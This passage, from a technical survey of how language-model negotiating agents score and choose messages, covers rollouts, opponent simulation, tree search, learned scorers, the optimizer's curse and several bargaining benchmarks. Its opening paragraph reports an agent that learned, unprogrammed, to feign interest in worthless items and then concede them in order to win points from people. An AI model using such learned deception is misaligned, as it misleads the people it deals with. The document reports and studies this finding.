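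Rollouts also produced a tactic that worked on people. The agent feigned interest in items that were worth nothing to it, then gave them up as if making a concession. In one conversation, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and four books and a ball were worth nothing to it. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it said that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest. The person accepted, and the agent scored 10 points to the person's 6. Nobody had programmed this tactic, which the researchers regard as learned deception.

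### Simulating one particular opponent

Simulating the opponent as a typical person works poorly when the opponent is unusual. Liu and colleagues study agents that bargain with the same opponent many times and use the record of earlier negotiations to simulate that opponent.

The proof that no fixed policy suits every opponent uses a hypothetical opponent who makes a deal only on hearing the message that the policy is least likely to send. If there are 1,000 possible messages, the sender chooses that message at most once in 1,000 negotiations on average, so it earns at most a thousandth of what it could have earned if it had known the opponent.

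Game theorists have had a method for learning about an opponent since 1951. In fictitious play, a player counts how often the opponent has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the opponent's policy, and chooses the best reply. Smooth fictitious play adds a little random noise to the value of each option first, so that the opponent can't predict the choice exactly. In round $t$, the player chooses

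$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\left[\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{t-1}\, r(a,b) + \eta_t\,\varepsilon_a\right]$$

where $n_b$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the opponent took action $b$, $r(a,b)$ is the player's payoff, $\varepsilon_a$ is the noise and $\eta_t$ sets its size.

Suppose the seller with a cost of 43 has met a buyer 10 times. The buyer was willing to pay 60 in four of those negotiations and at most 55 in the other six. Asking for 60 has an expected gain of 0.4 × 17 = 6.8, and asking for 55 has a certain gain of 12, so without noise the seller asks for 55. If the buyer is now willing to pay 60 every time, the seller needs 11 more negotiations before the frequency reaches 15/21 and asking for 60 looks better. Fictitious play weights old and new behaviour equally, so it responds slowly to an opponent who changes. (The example assumes that the seller finds out afterwards what the buyer would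 have paid, which a real seller often doesn't.)

In exchange, it limits the player's total shortfall compared with the best single action in hindsight. If the noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, that shortfall is guaranteed to grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. This guarantee holds for games with a fixed list of actions. It doesn't automatically carry over to conversation, where people rarely repeat a message exactly and nobody can calculate the best reply among all possible sentences.

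### From counting actions to simulating replies

Liu and colleagues replace the counting with a language model that plays the opponent. Its prompt contains the rules, the earlier negotiations and the current conversation, but not the opponent's private cost or budget. The model first summarises how the opponent has behaved, then replies as the opponent.

The prompt also tells the model to assume the best outcome for the sender when it is unsure. Suppose a seller has never asked this buyer for more than 55. In an optimistic simulation, the buyer accepts 58, so the seller asks for 58. If the real buyer refuses, the refusal goes into the record and improves later simulations. Over many negotiations, this exploration can be worth an occasional lost deal. A seller who will never meet the buyer again risks losing the deal without benefiting from better simulations later, so a designer should probably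 remove the instruction for one-off negotiations.

To approximate the best reply, the system drafts one message for each of five strategies and simulates the rest of the negotiation from each draft. In these simulations, the sender's ordinary language model writes the sender's later messages, and the opponent model writes the replies. The system adds no noise because the drafts and simulations are already random.

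These scores assume that the sender goes back to using its model's ordinary messages after the current one, but it will select among candidates again on its next turn. An ambitious opening that works only with careful follow-up may therefore score too low. For example, if the ordinary model would ask for 60 and then drop to 48 at the first objection, the simulated gain is 5, even if the real sender would have held out for 55.

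### Results in two bargaining games

Liu and colleagues tested the method in the price negotiation with a cost of 43 and a budget of 63, and in an exchange game. In the exchange game, one agent starts with 25 units of a resource worth 0.5 each to it and 5 units of another worth 2.5 each. The opponent's amounts and values are reversed. If they swap 25 units for 25, each gains 50, and one agent can gain at most 60 without making the other worse off. Each negotiation lasted up to 10 turns, and the researchers averaged the results over 10 runs. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash with its own memory of earlier negotiations.

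The table gives each model's improvement over the same model playing without selection.

| Model | Buyer | Seller | Exchange, moving first | Exchange, moving second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.02 ± 1.51 | +2.80 ± 2.06 | +30.65 ± 6.34 | +1.92 ± 0.68 |
| Qwen3 | +10.04 ± 2.03 | +18.54 ± 2.46 | +8.95 ± 6.23 | +29.65 ± 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 | +4.80 ± 1.68 | +14.74 ± 3.13 | +13.27 ± 4.84 | +6.08 ± 5.83 |

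All 12 changes are positive, though several are not much larger than their margins. The largest partly reflect weak starting points. The buyer and seller have only 20 units to divide, so if rewards are in the same units as the price, the ordinary Qwen seller must have earned less than 1.5 on average.

Simulation also wasn't always the reason for the improvement. Liu and colleagues tried a version in which a language model reads the drafts and picks one without simulating anything. This raised the Qwen seller's result by 18.10, almost as much as the full method did. For Llama moving first in the exchange game, it lowered the result by 3.84, while the full method raised it by 13.27. The full method did better than this version in 11 of the 12 cases.

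The exception was Llama moving second in the exchange game, where the full method's +6.08 was the lowest of the four selection methods. Reading the drafts gave +9.55 ± 5.88, and simulation with independently sampled drafts gave +7.92 ± 5.62, but with margins this wide the order could easily be chance. The full method's advantage is also unclear for the Claude buyer, where switching on the model's thinking mode gave +2.02 ± 1.39.

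The method can improve one side's results without hurting the other's. In the exchange game, the two agents' combined gain was highest when both used it. In the price negotiation, every deal splits the same 20 units, so the method can raise the total only by preventing talks from ending without a deal.

To check the rankings, the researchers also compared the draft that ranked first in simulations against the opponent model with the one that ranked first in simulations against the actual opponent. The two matched more often as the record of past negotiations grew. The actual opponent was also a language model.

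### Doing the whole simulation in one call

Liu and colleagues tested a much simpler method, in which a prompt asks the model to write the drafts, imagine how the negotiation continues after each one, and report the rewards, all in a single response. The model had to write out every imagined line of dialogue. This method did worse than separate simulation in 11 of the 12 cases. Claude moving second in the exchange game earned 11.15 ± 6.05 less than with no selection, and Llama moving first earned 16.26 ± 5.10 less.

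In the remaining case, again Llama moving second, the single call gave +10.34 ± 4.96, the best result of any method. The researchers had wondered whether models trained to reason mainly on mathematics and code could handle an opponent this way, and these results suggest the tested models mostly couldn't.

The single call worked better with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained 5.41 as a buyer against Llama, compared with 5.56 with separate simulation. In five of six tests against other companies' models, the single call ranked second to the full method. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so a current model might not need the separate calls.

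### The cost of simulation

In a 10-turn negotiation, an agent that moves second sends up to five messages, with eight, six, four, two and no turns left after them. If it writes five drafts of each message and runs one rollout per draft, it simulates up to 100 turns in total.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of drafts and measured token use (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). Each cell below gives the gain in reward and the number of tokens as a multiple of ordinary play.

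| Model | 2 drafts | 4 drafts | 10 drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.27 for 6× | +12.13 for 11× | +12.73 for 29× |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.07 for 5× | +4.73 for 13× | +6.47 for 26× |
| Qwen3 | +3.62 for 5× | +10.67 for 9× | +10.07 for 23× |
| Llama 3.3 | +1.93 for 4× | +8.82 for 6× | +14.60 for 13× |

Going from four drafts to ten roughly doubles token use, or more. Only Llama gained much from the extra drafts, and even that gain could be noise, since the margins of error on these gains run from about 4 to 9. Four or five drafts look like a sensible default.

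The drafts and their rollouts can run in parallel, so extra drafts don't have to delay the message. But the turns within a rollout must run in sequence, so a sender with eight turns left waits for eight simulated messages before it can send a real one.

### Searching a tree of dialogue

Letting the simulated sender select its messages too can make rollouts more realistic. In the 10-turn game, a rollout starting from the agent's first message would then grow from 8 simulated turns to 68, and further levels of selection would multiply that number again. Monte Carlo tree search gets some of the same benefit with less computation by building a tree of possible continuations and running most of its simulations on the branches that look promising.

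Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, applied this to conversations in which a chatbot asks someone to donate to a charity. Their system, GDP-Zero, searches over seven dialogue acts instead of individual sentences. At each point in the tree it picks the act $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

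where $Q(a)$ is the average result of the act so far, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. Suppose $c$ is 1, a logical appeal has averaged 0.4 over six tries and an emotional appeal has averaged 0.2 over two. The logical appeal gets 0.80 and the emotional one 1.14, so the search tries the emotional appeal next, despite its lower average.

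A language model then writes a message that performs the act, followed by the simulated person's reply. When the search reaches a sequence of acts it hasn't explored, it asks whether the person would like to donate instead of continuing to the end of the conversation. It samples ten answers and scores them from −1 (no donation) to 1 (donation). It adds the average to the record of every act on the path, then begins the next search from the same starting point. After the last search, GDP-Zero chooses the act it tried most often and sends the best-scoring message it wrote for that act.

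A simulated reply can easily be unrepresentative, which makes everything the search builds on it misleading. GDP-Zero therefore stores only the sequence of acts in the tree and keeps up to three wordings of each sequence. Yu and colleagues tested the system with different parts removed and found that this feature contributed the most to persuasiveness.

Planning made practically no difference with 10 searches per message, which took 36 seconds. ChatGPT, used as a judge, preferred the planned message to an unplanned one 50.9% of the time. With 50 searches, this rose to 59.3%, but each message took over 12 minutes. These times are for a 2023 model and would be shorter today. With a higher starting value for untried acts, 10 searches were enough to reach 57.8%.

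In live conversations, people rated GDP-Zero more convincing than plain ChatGPT (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5) and less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). The measured probability of donating was 0.79 against 0.73, but with about 40 people in each group, that difference could well be due to chance. To use GDP-Zero for haggling, a designer would need to ask a different question at the end of each search, because a buyer's willingness to make a deal doesn't indicate the price.

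*Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses tree search to choose moves but not messages. Its agent plays Avalon, a game in which players with hidden roles discuss whom to trust and then vote. A language model writes a short program that estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position, and tree search uses the program to choose votes and other moves. There are too many possible sentences to search in the same way, so before speaking, the agent answers a worksheet of questions, such as which players it suspects and why.

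Simulated games improve the worksheets before play, so the agent doesn't need to simulate anything during play to choose its words. Worksheets scored 0.88 when the feedback came from games among a varied group of agents, 0.62 when it came from games against one fixed opponent, and 0.37 when it came from a language model's criticism. In 30 games with people, the agents won 33.3% and the people won 36.7%, a difference well within the margin of error.

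*From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) uses tree search to choose which of several language models should write the next reply. For each option, a simulated user continues the conversation to its end. A negotiator could use the same method to decide when a message is important enough to justify a more expensive model.

### Learning to score drafts in advance

An agent can also run its simulations before the negotiation and train a scorer on the results. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) does this for a seven-player game in which two secret werewolves try to eliminate the others without getting caught. A language model first guesses everyone's role, then drafts statements one at a time, with instructions to make each strategically different from the earlier ones.

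A small network chooses among the drafts. It compares an embedding of the situation with an embedding of each draft and gives every draft a probability. Reinforcement learning trains the network over many games against earlier versions of itself and against language models with fixed playing styles. During play, the network scores the drafts in one pass, without simulating any conversation.

Writing several drafts helped only when the trained scorer chose among them. Playing against copies of itself, the full agent won 30% of its games as a villager and 70% as a werewolf. Against the same opponents, an agent whose language model picked the draft itself won 23% and 61%, and an agent that wrote only one draft won 22% and 61%.

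*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same weakness in more general tasks. Models often produced a correct solution among their attempts but couldn't reliably identify it. Bargaining may be easier, since choosing a draft by reading the candidates improved on ordinary play in 9 of Liu and colleagues' 12 cases.

The Werewolf scorer outputs probabilities instead of payoffs because always sending the top draft would make the agent predictable. A language model is bad at randomising on its own. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play rock-paper-scissors 100 times, it correctly explained every time that it should choose at random, but it still favoured rock. In games with six people, their full agent won 52% of games overall, the same as a human player in that seat, while a plain language-model agent won 42%.

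Newer work trains scorers on simulated conversations. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) describes a network that estimates the value of each dialogue strategy at a given point in a conversation. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimate and the payoff that the simulated conversation reached. The method simulates extra continuations from some points to compare strategies, and each continuation updates only the strategy it tried. Counting untried strategies as zero would wrongly train the network to treat them as worthless.

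*STRETCH the Boundaries* uses rollouts to train the model that writes the messages. GPT-4o-mini plays the seller, and a buyer's reply earns a reward in proportion to the number of simulated continuations that end in a deal within the buyer's target budget. This reward only approximates the buyer's payoff. If the target is 55, a reply that leads to a price of 54 counts as much as one that leads to 45, so the training rewards reaching an acceptable deal more than getting a lower price.

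A learned scorer can be accurate on average and still rank the drafts incorrectly in a single situation. For air-conditioning control, *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) checked a learned scorer against direct simulation in 10 situations, and the scorer picked the best candidate in only five. The paper rejected it as a judge of candidates, although it had been useful for training a controller. Ten situations in another field prove little about negotiation, but a designer can run the same check with simulated conversations before relying on a scorer.

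### Scoring deals with a formula

With many parties, simulating the rest of the negotiation may take too much computation. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) tests three quick estimates of what a party's position is worth. The simplest counts only the value of the current commitments. An optimistic estimate assumes that everything good for the party will happen anyway, so it scores a new commitment by the harm it could do. A pessimistic estimate assumes that the others will complete whatever hurts the party, so it favors commitments that bring benefits. The same commitment can score well on one estimate and badly on another, so the choice of estimate can determine what the party proposes.

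When two parties divide a few items, an agent can score every possible deal. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) gives each division the score

$$\text{score}(d) = U_{\text{self}}(d) + \lambda\, E[U_{\text{opp}}(d)]$$

where the expectation averages over six possible rankings of the opponent's priorities, weighted by their current probabilities. In the main experiments λ is 1, so a deal worth 16 to each side (a total of 32) scores higher than one worth 20 to the agent and 10 to the opponent (a total of 30). The agent gives up 4 points for a deal that the opponent is more likely to accept. But the formula contains no probability of acceptance, so it can't tell whether the opponent would have taken the 10.

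Kong and colleagues' trade negotiator also works without simulating future play. A planner chooses a product, a main demand, a limit on concessions and a fallback, and a language model writes a message that fits the plan. Before the country signs anything, fixed rules reject terms it can't support.

### Which method to use

| Method | What it needs | Cost per message | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
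| Rollouts with a typical partner | A model that can write both sides | 50 simulated conversations in the 2017 system | People walk away where the simulated partner gives in |
| Rollouts with a model of this opponent | Records of earlier negotiations with the same opponent | About 6 to 13 times the tokens of ordinary play, with four drafts | The records are few, or the opponent changes |
| Tree search | A list of dialogue acts and a way to judge unfinished conversations | 36 seconds for 10 searches in 2023 | The simulated replies are unrepresentative |
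| Learned scorer | Many simulated games for training | One pass through a small network, plus drafting | Opponents differ from those in training |
| Formula over deals | A list of possible deals and an estimate of the opponent's preferences | Very little computing | Wording and the chance of refusal don't count |

The number of negotiations matters as much as the accuracy of each method. A company that negotiates with the same supplier every month can collect the records that Liu and colleagues' method needs. A shop that negotiates with thousands of strangers has no such records, but it can train a scorer once and use it with every customer. For example, if training takes 20,000 simulated games of 10 turns each, or 200,000 turns, rollouts that simulate 100 turns per negotiation would reach the same total after 2,000 customers.

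## Errors in the estimated payoff

All the scoring methods produce estimates, and choosing the highest estimate introduces a separate error, even if the response model is perfect.

Suppose that a simulated buyer accepts the seller's three drafts exactly as often as the real one does (40%, 70% and 95%), and that the seller runs one rollout per draft. The seller picks "60 is my lowest" whenever the simulated buyer accepts it, for a score of 17. If that draft is refused but "I can do 55" is accepted, the seller picks "I can do 55", for a score of 12. If both are refused, it picks "50 today". The
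 chosen draft's score averages 13.0, but its true expected payoff averages only 7.45, so the seller expects about 75% more than it will get. Picking a draft at random would earn 7.28 on average, so the simulations add very little. With 100 rollouts per draft, the seller would pick "I can do 55" about 19 times in 20.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this problem arises generally when choosing by estimated value. A candidate can rank first because it is good or because its error happened to be positive, and often for both reasons. The top estimate is therefore too high on average, even if the estimates for all the candidates taken together are not.

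The simplest case has several candidates with the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $s$.

| Number of candidates | Average excess in the top score |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 5 | 1.16s |
| 8 | 1.42s |
| 30 | 2.04s |

For example, if all five of a seller's drafts are worth 8 and $s$ is 2, the best-looking one scores 10.3 on average.

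If the candidates' true payoffs differ, the best candidate is chosen more often, and the chosen candidate's estimated payoff exceeds its true payoff by less. Smith and Winkler simulated this for three options with evenly spaced true values. They later corrected an error in the simulation that had made the excess look much too small (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

| Gap between true values | Excess as first printed | Corrected excess | Chance of choosing the best |
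| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85s | 0.85s | 33% |
| 1s | 0.22s | 0.54s | 73% |
| 2s | 0.05s | 0.21s | 92% |
| 3s | 0.00s | 0.07s | 98% |

So even a chooser who finds the best option 73% of the time still expects about half a standard deviation too much.

Message scores break the assumption of independent errors, because the same response model produces every score. If the model makes the buyer too agreeable, all the scores go up. When the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the excess caused by selection is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half. The shared part of the error doesn't affect which draft is chosen, but it still makes the seller too optimistic about every draft.

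The errors also need not be normally distributed. A response model can have a specific flaw, like the one that led Lewis and colleagues' agent to open its counter-offers with "Deal". A draft that triggers such a flaw can score far above the others.

### When an inflated score leads to a bad decision

If the sender has to send one of the drafts and the errors are equally large for all of them, the draft with the highest score is still the best choice given the available information. Its payoff will, on average, be lower than its score.

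The inflation does harm when the sender compares the top draft with an option whose value it knows. Suppose the buyer has offered 53, which would give the seller a certain gain of 10, and the seller's best draft scores 11. If that score is 2 too high, the seller turns down 10 for 9.

Choosing the message with the highest score does harm when some scores are more uncertain than others. An unusual threat may appear rarely in the response model's data, so its score has a larger error and is more likely to rank first by chance. Liu and colleagues instruct their opponent model to assume the best outcome for the sender when it is unsure, which adds to the problem by raising the scores of the messages for which the model has the least evidence.

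### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a distribution describing how much the true values of such candidates usually vary. If that distribution and the errors are normal, the adjusted value of draft $i$ is

$$\hat{v}_i = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}\,(x_i - \mu)$$

Here $x_i$ is the draft's score, $\mu$ is the mean of the scores, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the error in that draft's score. The fraction lies between 0 and 1. The larger $s_i$ is, the further the formula moves the score towards the mean.

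Suppose the seller's five drafts score 11, 9, 8, 7 and 5, with a mean of 8 and a variance of 5. The variance of the scores is roughly the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors, so if $s = 2$, then $\tau^2 = 5 - 4 = 1$. The fraction is 1/5, and the top score shrinks from 11 to 8.6, so the seller should now accept the offer of 53. If $s = 1$, then $\tau^2 = 4$, the fraction is 4/5 and the top score shrinks only to 10.4, so the seller should send the draft.

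The seller therefore needs a decent estimate of $s$. It can estimate the part due to chance in the rollouts from how much their payoffs vary. It can detect the part due to a wrong response model only by comparing its predictions with what real recipients did. Five scores are too few to estimate a variance well, so a designer should pool the scores from many earlier turns.

Shrinking can change the order of the drafts only if their errors $s$ differ. Suppose $\mu = 8$ and $\tau = 2$. An ordinary request scores 9 with an error of 1, and an unusual threat scores 10 with an error of 3. The request shrinks to 8.8 and the threat to about 8.6, so the seller should send the request.

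*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) describes using a second, independent estimate as another check. A sender can use one set of rollouts to choose a draft and a fresh set to estimate its value. The luck that helped the draft win doesn't affect the second estimate.

Neither method removes an error that all the estimates share. If an overly agreeable simulated buyer adds 3 to every score, the mean is also 3 too high, so shrinking the scores towards it leaves the error in place. Fresh rollouts with the same simulated buyer will contain the same error.

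### Why it is safer to reject only the worst drafts

Best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring draft, whose score is the most inflated on average. If all eight of Cicero's drafts have the same true value, the top draft's score is too high by an average of 1.42s, where s is the standard deviation of the scoring error. Picking at random from the top five reduces the average inflation to 0.55s.

The difference is larger when the response model has specific flaws. For example, one draft in 20 might contain a phrase that the model badly overrates. Such a draft would score above every draft without the phrase but do poorly with a real recipient.

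| Selection rule | Chance of sending a flawed draft |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 5% |
| Drop the lowest three of eight | 8% |
| Best of 5 | 23% |
| Best of 8 | 34% |
| Best of 30 | 79% |

A larger pool of drafts is more likely to contain a good one, but also more likely to contain one whose payoff is overestimated because of a flaw in the estimator. Best-of-N selects the draft with the highest estimate, so a single overestimated draft will be chosen over better ones if its estimate is the highest.

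The filter can also discard a good draft because its estimated payoff is too low. This usually does little harm, since five other drafts remain.

### How errors build up over a conversation

A rollout contains several simulated replies, and each of them can be wrong. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can distort a score. They measure the error in a predicted reply by the total variation distance between the real and the predicted probabilities. The usual definition is half the sum of the absolute differences:

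$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, \hat{P}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r} \left| P(r) - \hat{P}(r) \right|$$

For example, suppose a buyer accepts with probability 0.70, refuses with probability 0.20 and makes a counter-offer with probability 0.10. If the model predicts 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, the distance between the two distributions is 0.05.

Their Theorem 4.4 assumes payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\epsilon_j$ be the largest distance that can occur at the opponent's turn $j$, whatever has happened before. Then for any policy the sender follows,

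$$\left| V_{\text{simulated}} - V_{\text{real}} \right| \le \sum_{j} \epsilon_j$$

where the sum runs over the opponent's remaining turns. In a 10-turn negotiation that the sender opens, the opponent has five turns. An error of 0.05 at each allows the value to be wrong by 0.25. In the price negotiation, where 20 units are at stake, that is 5 units. The seller's best two drafts differ by only 1.6, so the theorem can't guarantee that even a fairly accurate opponent model ranks them correctly.

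The errors add up because each turn gives the real and simulated conversations another chance to diverge. If the distance between real and simulated replies is 0.05, we can pair the replies so that they differ only 5% of the time. The conversations stay identical as long as the paired replies match. Over five turns, the chance that they ever diverge is at most $1 - 0.95^5$, or 22.6%. Once they diverge, the payoffs can differ by at most 1, so the expected payoffs differ by at most about 0.226. The theorem's 0.25 is a slightly looser bound.

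The limit is 0.05 for a message with only one reply still to come. Scores are therefore likely to be least reliable for the opening message, so a designer who shrinks scores should shrink those of early messages more.

The limit describes the worst case, in which every error pushes the payoff in the same direction. It can also be far too pessimistic for conversation, because Liu and colleagues count the text of a reply as part of the opponent's action. If the model always writes "No thanks" where the buyer always writes "Too much for me", the distance is 1, the largest possible, and the theorem gives no guarantee, even though the mistake may not matter at all. A designer would do better to group replies by what they lead to, such as acceptance, refusal or a particular counter-offer.

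### A missing factor of two

In the second part of the theorem, Liu and colleagues state that a sender who plays the best policy against its opponent model loses at most $\sum_j \epsilon_j$ in payoff compared with the best policy against the real opponent. Their paper names the total variation distance but gives no formula for it. Under the usual half-sum definition, this bound is wrong and should be twice as large.

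A case with one reply and two possible messages shows this. Each message earns 1 if the buyer accepts and 0 otherwise.

| Message | Real chance of acceptance | Predicted chance | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.455 | 0.505 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.545 | 0.495 | 0.05 |

The sender chooses A because the model gives it the higher chance, and earns 0.455. It could have earned 0.545, so it loses 0.09, which is more than the stated limit of 0.05. The model overrated A and underrated the other message, and the loss can include both errors.

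The proof uses only the fact that taking a maximum doesn't enlarge errors. This shows that the best simulated value is within $\sum_j \epsilon_j$ of the best real value. But the sender then has to play its chosen policy against the real opponent, and that policy's real value can be lower than its simulated value by as much as another $\sum_j \epsilon_j$.

Some authors define the distance as the full sum, without the half. Under that definition, the distances in the table are 0.10, and both parts of the theorem hold. The paper doesn't make clear which definition it uses, though the first step of the proof fits the half-sum exactly. With the half-sum, the sender could lose up to 0.5, or 10 of the 20 units, from five errors of 0.05. Liu and colleagues are still right that losses grow in proportion to the errors.

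### Knowing what the other side wants

These limits suggest that a better model of the recipient would improve results. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving language models information about the recipient directly.

The researchers had agents negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. Each agent had random private weights for them. The results were scaled so that 0 was an agent's walk-away point and 1 its ideal contract. The researchers gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible items. The prompt also explained how to use the list, for instance by demanding something in return for anything the other side badly wanted.

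The table gives the results for Qwen3-235B, with 100 trials per row.

| Who had the information | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller raised the buyer's result by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of Qwen, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. Given the standard errors, chance could explain the seller's losses in both cases, but it is clearer that the information didn't help the seller.

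These averages may cover only completed deals, as the paper states for its other experiment. If they do, and each failure is instead counted as 0, the Qwen buyer's average would be about 0.56 with or without an informed seller, and the seller's would fall from 0.39 to 0.31. The DeepSeek buyer would still gain, because its failure rate hardly changed.

The informed agents had understood the information. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about the other side from its written reasoning, then checked them against that side's five largest weights. Accuracy among the informed agents passed about 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation. Before any offer, one informed buyer correctly noted that the seller wanted a high price, preferred sedans and liked annual service.

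Sellers failed to trade concessions. They tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted, and on those turns they usually gained nothing on their own priorities. When the two sides wanted different options for items such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price. In the sedan sales, the final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

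The researchers then made both agents write a plan before every offer, naming something to give up, something to demand and a package combining the two. With both sides informed, the share of Qwen negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. The DeepSeek results were similar, but failures rose less. In one example, a buyer proposed a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller answered by offering accessories in exchange for cutting the allowance back to $5,000. Each plan makes sense on its own, but the two work against each other.

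None of these agents drafted several offers and scored them, so the experiment doesn't show that selection by expected payoff fails. A selector with the seller's weights would calculate how much each concession lowers the seller's payoff, and could reject an offer that concedes the interior and gets nothing in return. The result may even be a reason to add a selection step, and Cosentino and colleagues suggest an explicit search over sequences of offers.

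If a model tends to make concessions, all the drafts it generates for the selector may be too generous, and scoring them can't add a firmer one. If the same model also plays the recipient in the rollouts, it may give in too easily, as Lewis and colleagues' simulated partner did, and demanding messages will then score too high.

### Counterparts whose behaviour is known

When two language models bargain, it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from bad predictions or from bad use of good ones. *TERMS-Bench* separates these causes by making the counterpart a program. The evaluator knows the program's rules and its hidden type, which consists of a reservation value, a level of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

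The program never accepts an offer worse than its reservation value. It is more likely to accept other offers when the price is better, its need is more urgent or less time remains, with adjustments for how the agent has been making concessions. Because these rules are explicit, Zhang and colleagues can calculate a reference policy for the game and measure how far each agent falls short of it. They tested each of 13 language models on the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no price that both sides could accept.

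Twelve of the 13 models closed more than 90% of possible deals, but they differed widely in how much of the available gain they kept.

| Agent | Possible deals closed | Share of the gain, counting failures as zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 |
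| Fixed rule, conceding 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 0.387 |

Doubao closed the most deals but kept much less value than Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 missed about one possible deal in 20 and still came second in value kept. A scorer that rewards reaching agreement would therefore rank these agents in the wrong order.

The program's messages can carry real clues about its stance, and Zhang and colleagues muted those clues in some versions of the test. All 13 models earned less when the clues were present, by 0.009 to 0.063 of the available gain, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for nine of them. Friendly messages led the agents to concede too much, and pressure made them play worse. When the researchers repeated the test with prices from 831 Amazon products, the loss was smaller for all 11 models tested, probably because a public reference price gave the agents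 something else to go by.

More evidence didn't improve the agents' stated beliefs about the counterpart either. For the frontier models, the error in these beliefs stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but only a middling share of the gain (0.601).

Zhang and colleagues then gave some agents the exact probabilities for the counterpart's type, calculated by Bayes' rule after each round. In another condition, they told the agent the true type. The improvement from the exact probabilities measures how much the agent had lost through poor inference. The additional improvement from the true type measures how much it had lost through uncertainty about the type. Any remaining gap to the reference policy comes from failing to act well on full information.

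For Claude Opus 4.7, the exact probabilities closed only 1% of the gap, and the true type closed the rest. For Grok 4.20, the probabilities closed 18% and the true type closed the other 82%. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the probabilities than without them, and 98% of its gap remained even with the true type.

A selection step could help an agent like Claude Opus 4.7 by averaging each offer's payoff over the possible types. A language model that only reads the probabilities in its prompt may fail to do this. But the benefit is probably smaller than the 99% figure suggests, because the agent cannot determine from the conversation alone which type it is facing.

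*TERMS-Bench* is less informative about wording because its rules for accepting an offer don't depend on how the agent's message is worded. A polite demand and a rude one at the same price are equally likely to succeed. A designer could still use the benchmark to measure the optimizer's curse in a selector for prices by comparing each chosen offer's score with its true expected payoff.

### Payoffs that a single deal leaves out

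An exact estimate is still misleading if it measures the wrong quantity. For example, a scorer based only on the price in completed deals ignores failed negotiations, so it can give high scores to messages that drive recipients away.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied this trade-off in a competition for which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer. The last two involved several issues, so both parties could gain by trading one issue against another. Every agent was told that it could walk away. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the version in PNAS covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan.

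In the first version, Vaccaro and colleagues used a language model to rate how much each prompt emphasised warmth, and compared the ratings with the results. Agents with colder prompts failed to reach a deal significantly more often. In completed deals, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more. But across all the rental and job negotiations, including the failures, warm agents earned more than cold ones. A scorer based only on completed deals would therefore have underestimated the payoff of warmth.

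This is a correlation between prompts and results, and people who write warm prompts may also write better prompts in other ways. The choice of model probably matters too. In *TERMS-Bench*, GPT-4o-mini closed only about half of the possible deals, while newer models closed nearly all. An agent that rarely loses a deal has less to gain from warmth, at least in the current deal.

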